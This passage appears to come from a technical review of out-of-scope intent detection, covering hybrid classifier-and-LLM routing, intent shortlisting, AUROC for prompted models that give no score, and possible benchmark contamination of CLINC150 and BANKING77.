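A hybrid system reduces both by using a small classifier for the messages it predicts with high confidence. Arora, Jain and Merugu ran their sentence encoder up to 20 times per message with random parts switched off, and called a language model only if the predictions disagreed enough. With Claude 3 Haiku as the language model, the average delay fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, but the average F1 also fell, from 0.736 to 0.697. Most of the F1 loss was on a dataset whose test messages came from a different source than the training data.

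This design can miss same-domain shift because out-of-scope messages that the classifier confidently accepts never reach the language model, and a balance question may well be such a message. UDRIL, the system from *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, was tested on messages to a fitness-supplement shop. Between 70% and 96% of the out-of-scope messages reached the language model, depending on the threshold. At the setting where only 70% reached it, the system could not catch more than 70% of them, however good the language model was. Xu and colleagues add that routing decisions become unstable when the kinds of messages change over time.

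Adding a language model as a second stage can also make out-of-scope detection worse. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) tested this on television dialogues with 30 intents. BERT alone, treating every uncertain message as out-of-scope, reached an F1 of 49.4% on out-of-scope messages. Sending the uncertain messages to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lowered this to 28.5%, and sending them to Llama 3 70B lowered it to 8.7%, because the language models assigned many out-of-scope messages to known intents. Accuracy on known intents rose from 10.5% with BERT alone to 41.4% with DeepSeek-R1. The task is also hard for people, who reached an out-of-scope F1 of 62.8%.

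Fine-tuning the language model can reduce this problem. UDRIL's developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B using the incomplete intent lists described earlier, then tested it on 6,492 messages from their own company's assistant, sending every message to the language model. Fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught from 40.3% to 69.8%, with almost no change in precision. Accuracy on known intents rose from 76.8% to 85.6%.

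Many hybrids also shorten the list of intents. An early example, *Exploring Zero and Few-shot Techniques for Intent Classification* (2023), retrieved the five intents most similar to the message, mainly to save time and money. Castillo-López and colleagues instead kept BERT's most probable intents until their probabilities added up to 85%. This raised DeepSeek-R1's out-of-scope F1 from 33.3% to 45.0% on dialogues with a hospital reception robot, but by only one point on the television dialogues.

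If a short list leaves out the correct intent, a model that follows its instructions will reject a valid request. Castillo-López and colleagues' lists contained the correct intent slightly more than 90% of the time on validation data. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) gives small language models five candidates for each voice request but doesn't separately measure how often the correct one is among them, so we can't tell whether a wrong rejection comes from the language model or from the list.

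### Answers without a score

A prompted model that replies with a class name or "unknown" gives no score to compare with a threshold. FPR95 is then undefined unless the model happens to accept exactly 95% of the known texts. It is still possible to compute an AUROC by scoring every accepted text as 1 and every rejected text as 0, as Arora, Jain and Merugu did. If the model accepts a share a of ID texts and rejects a share r of OOD texts, a random ID text scores higher than a random OOD text with probability a·r. They tie with probability a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r. Counting ties as half gives

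AUROC = (a + r) / 2.

For Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150, this is about (0.965 + 0.856)/2, or 0.91. It comes from one operating point, whereas the 0.984 for Podolskiy and colleagues' detector comes from a full ranking. A prompted model that could also rank the texts within each group would usually have a higher AUROC, so comparing the two numbers puts Haiku at a disadvantage. Arora, Jain and Merugu's comparison with the sentence encoder has the same problem, because the encoder had continuous scores.

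Asking the model for a numeric score, as Yang, Nian and colleagues did, allows a proper ranking of the texts. They warn that models are often overconfident in these scores. Overconfidence alone doesn't change AUROC if the order is right, but giving many texts the same extreme score creates ties. The output format also matters, since Llama 3.1 gave every text a score of 0 when it had to give the score before the explanation. Even with the explanation first, it sometimes repeated itself until it reached its output limit. For a story about an Australian tour company, it kept writing that travel was "not listed, but the closest is Sports". The researchers excluded these failures from the results, including 552 of about 32,000 AG News texts for Llama 3.1.

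Token probabilities are another possible score. Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the generated label to measure confidence, but only on a dataset with short labels, because models often departed from the exact wording of longer ones. *Text Meets Topology* prompts the model for a class number, with one number reserved for texts that fit no class. The probability of the reserved number could serve as an OOD score if the provider makes token probabilities available.

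### Test sets the model may have seen

CLINC150 and BANKING77 have been public since 2019 and 2020, so their queries and labels may be in a language model's pretraining data. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* checked for this by replacing the underscores in BANKING77's label names with hyphens. When the correct label was missing and Llama 3 made up its own, it still used underscores, which suggests that the original labels were in its training data. The other four models used hyphens, but this doesn't rule out that they were trained on the original labels too, because they may have copied the format in the prompt.

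Such exposure could make a class hold-out test too easy. A model that has memorised the full list of BANKING77 labels may recognise that a query belongs to one of the missing ones, which it couldn't do for an intent that nobody had written down. CLINC150's public files also label which queries are out of scope, which is a further problem. Rodrigues and Vas do not report checking for either kind of exposure. Frozen embedding models may have been trained on the same files, but they don't generate labels, so they have less opportunity to use what they memorised.

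Arora, Jain and Merugu replaced label names with arbitrary ones such as "Label-12" and relied on descriptions and examples. This prevents a model from matching a memorised query to its original label name, though the model may still have memorised the query. Private messages, like those used to test UDRIL, are less likely to have appeared in training data, but other researchers can't repeat the test. Developers could instead write new intents and queries after the model's training data ends, hold out some of the intents, and publish the set after running the test.
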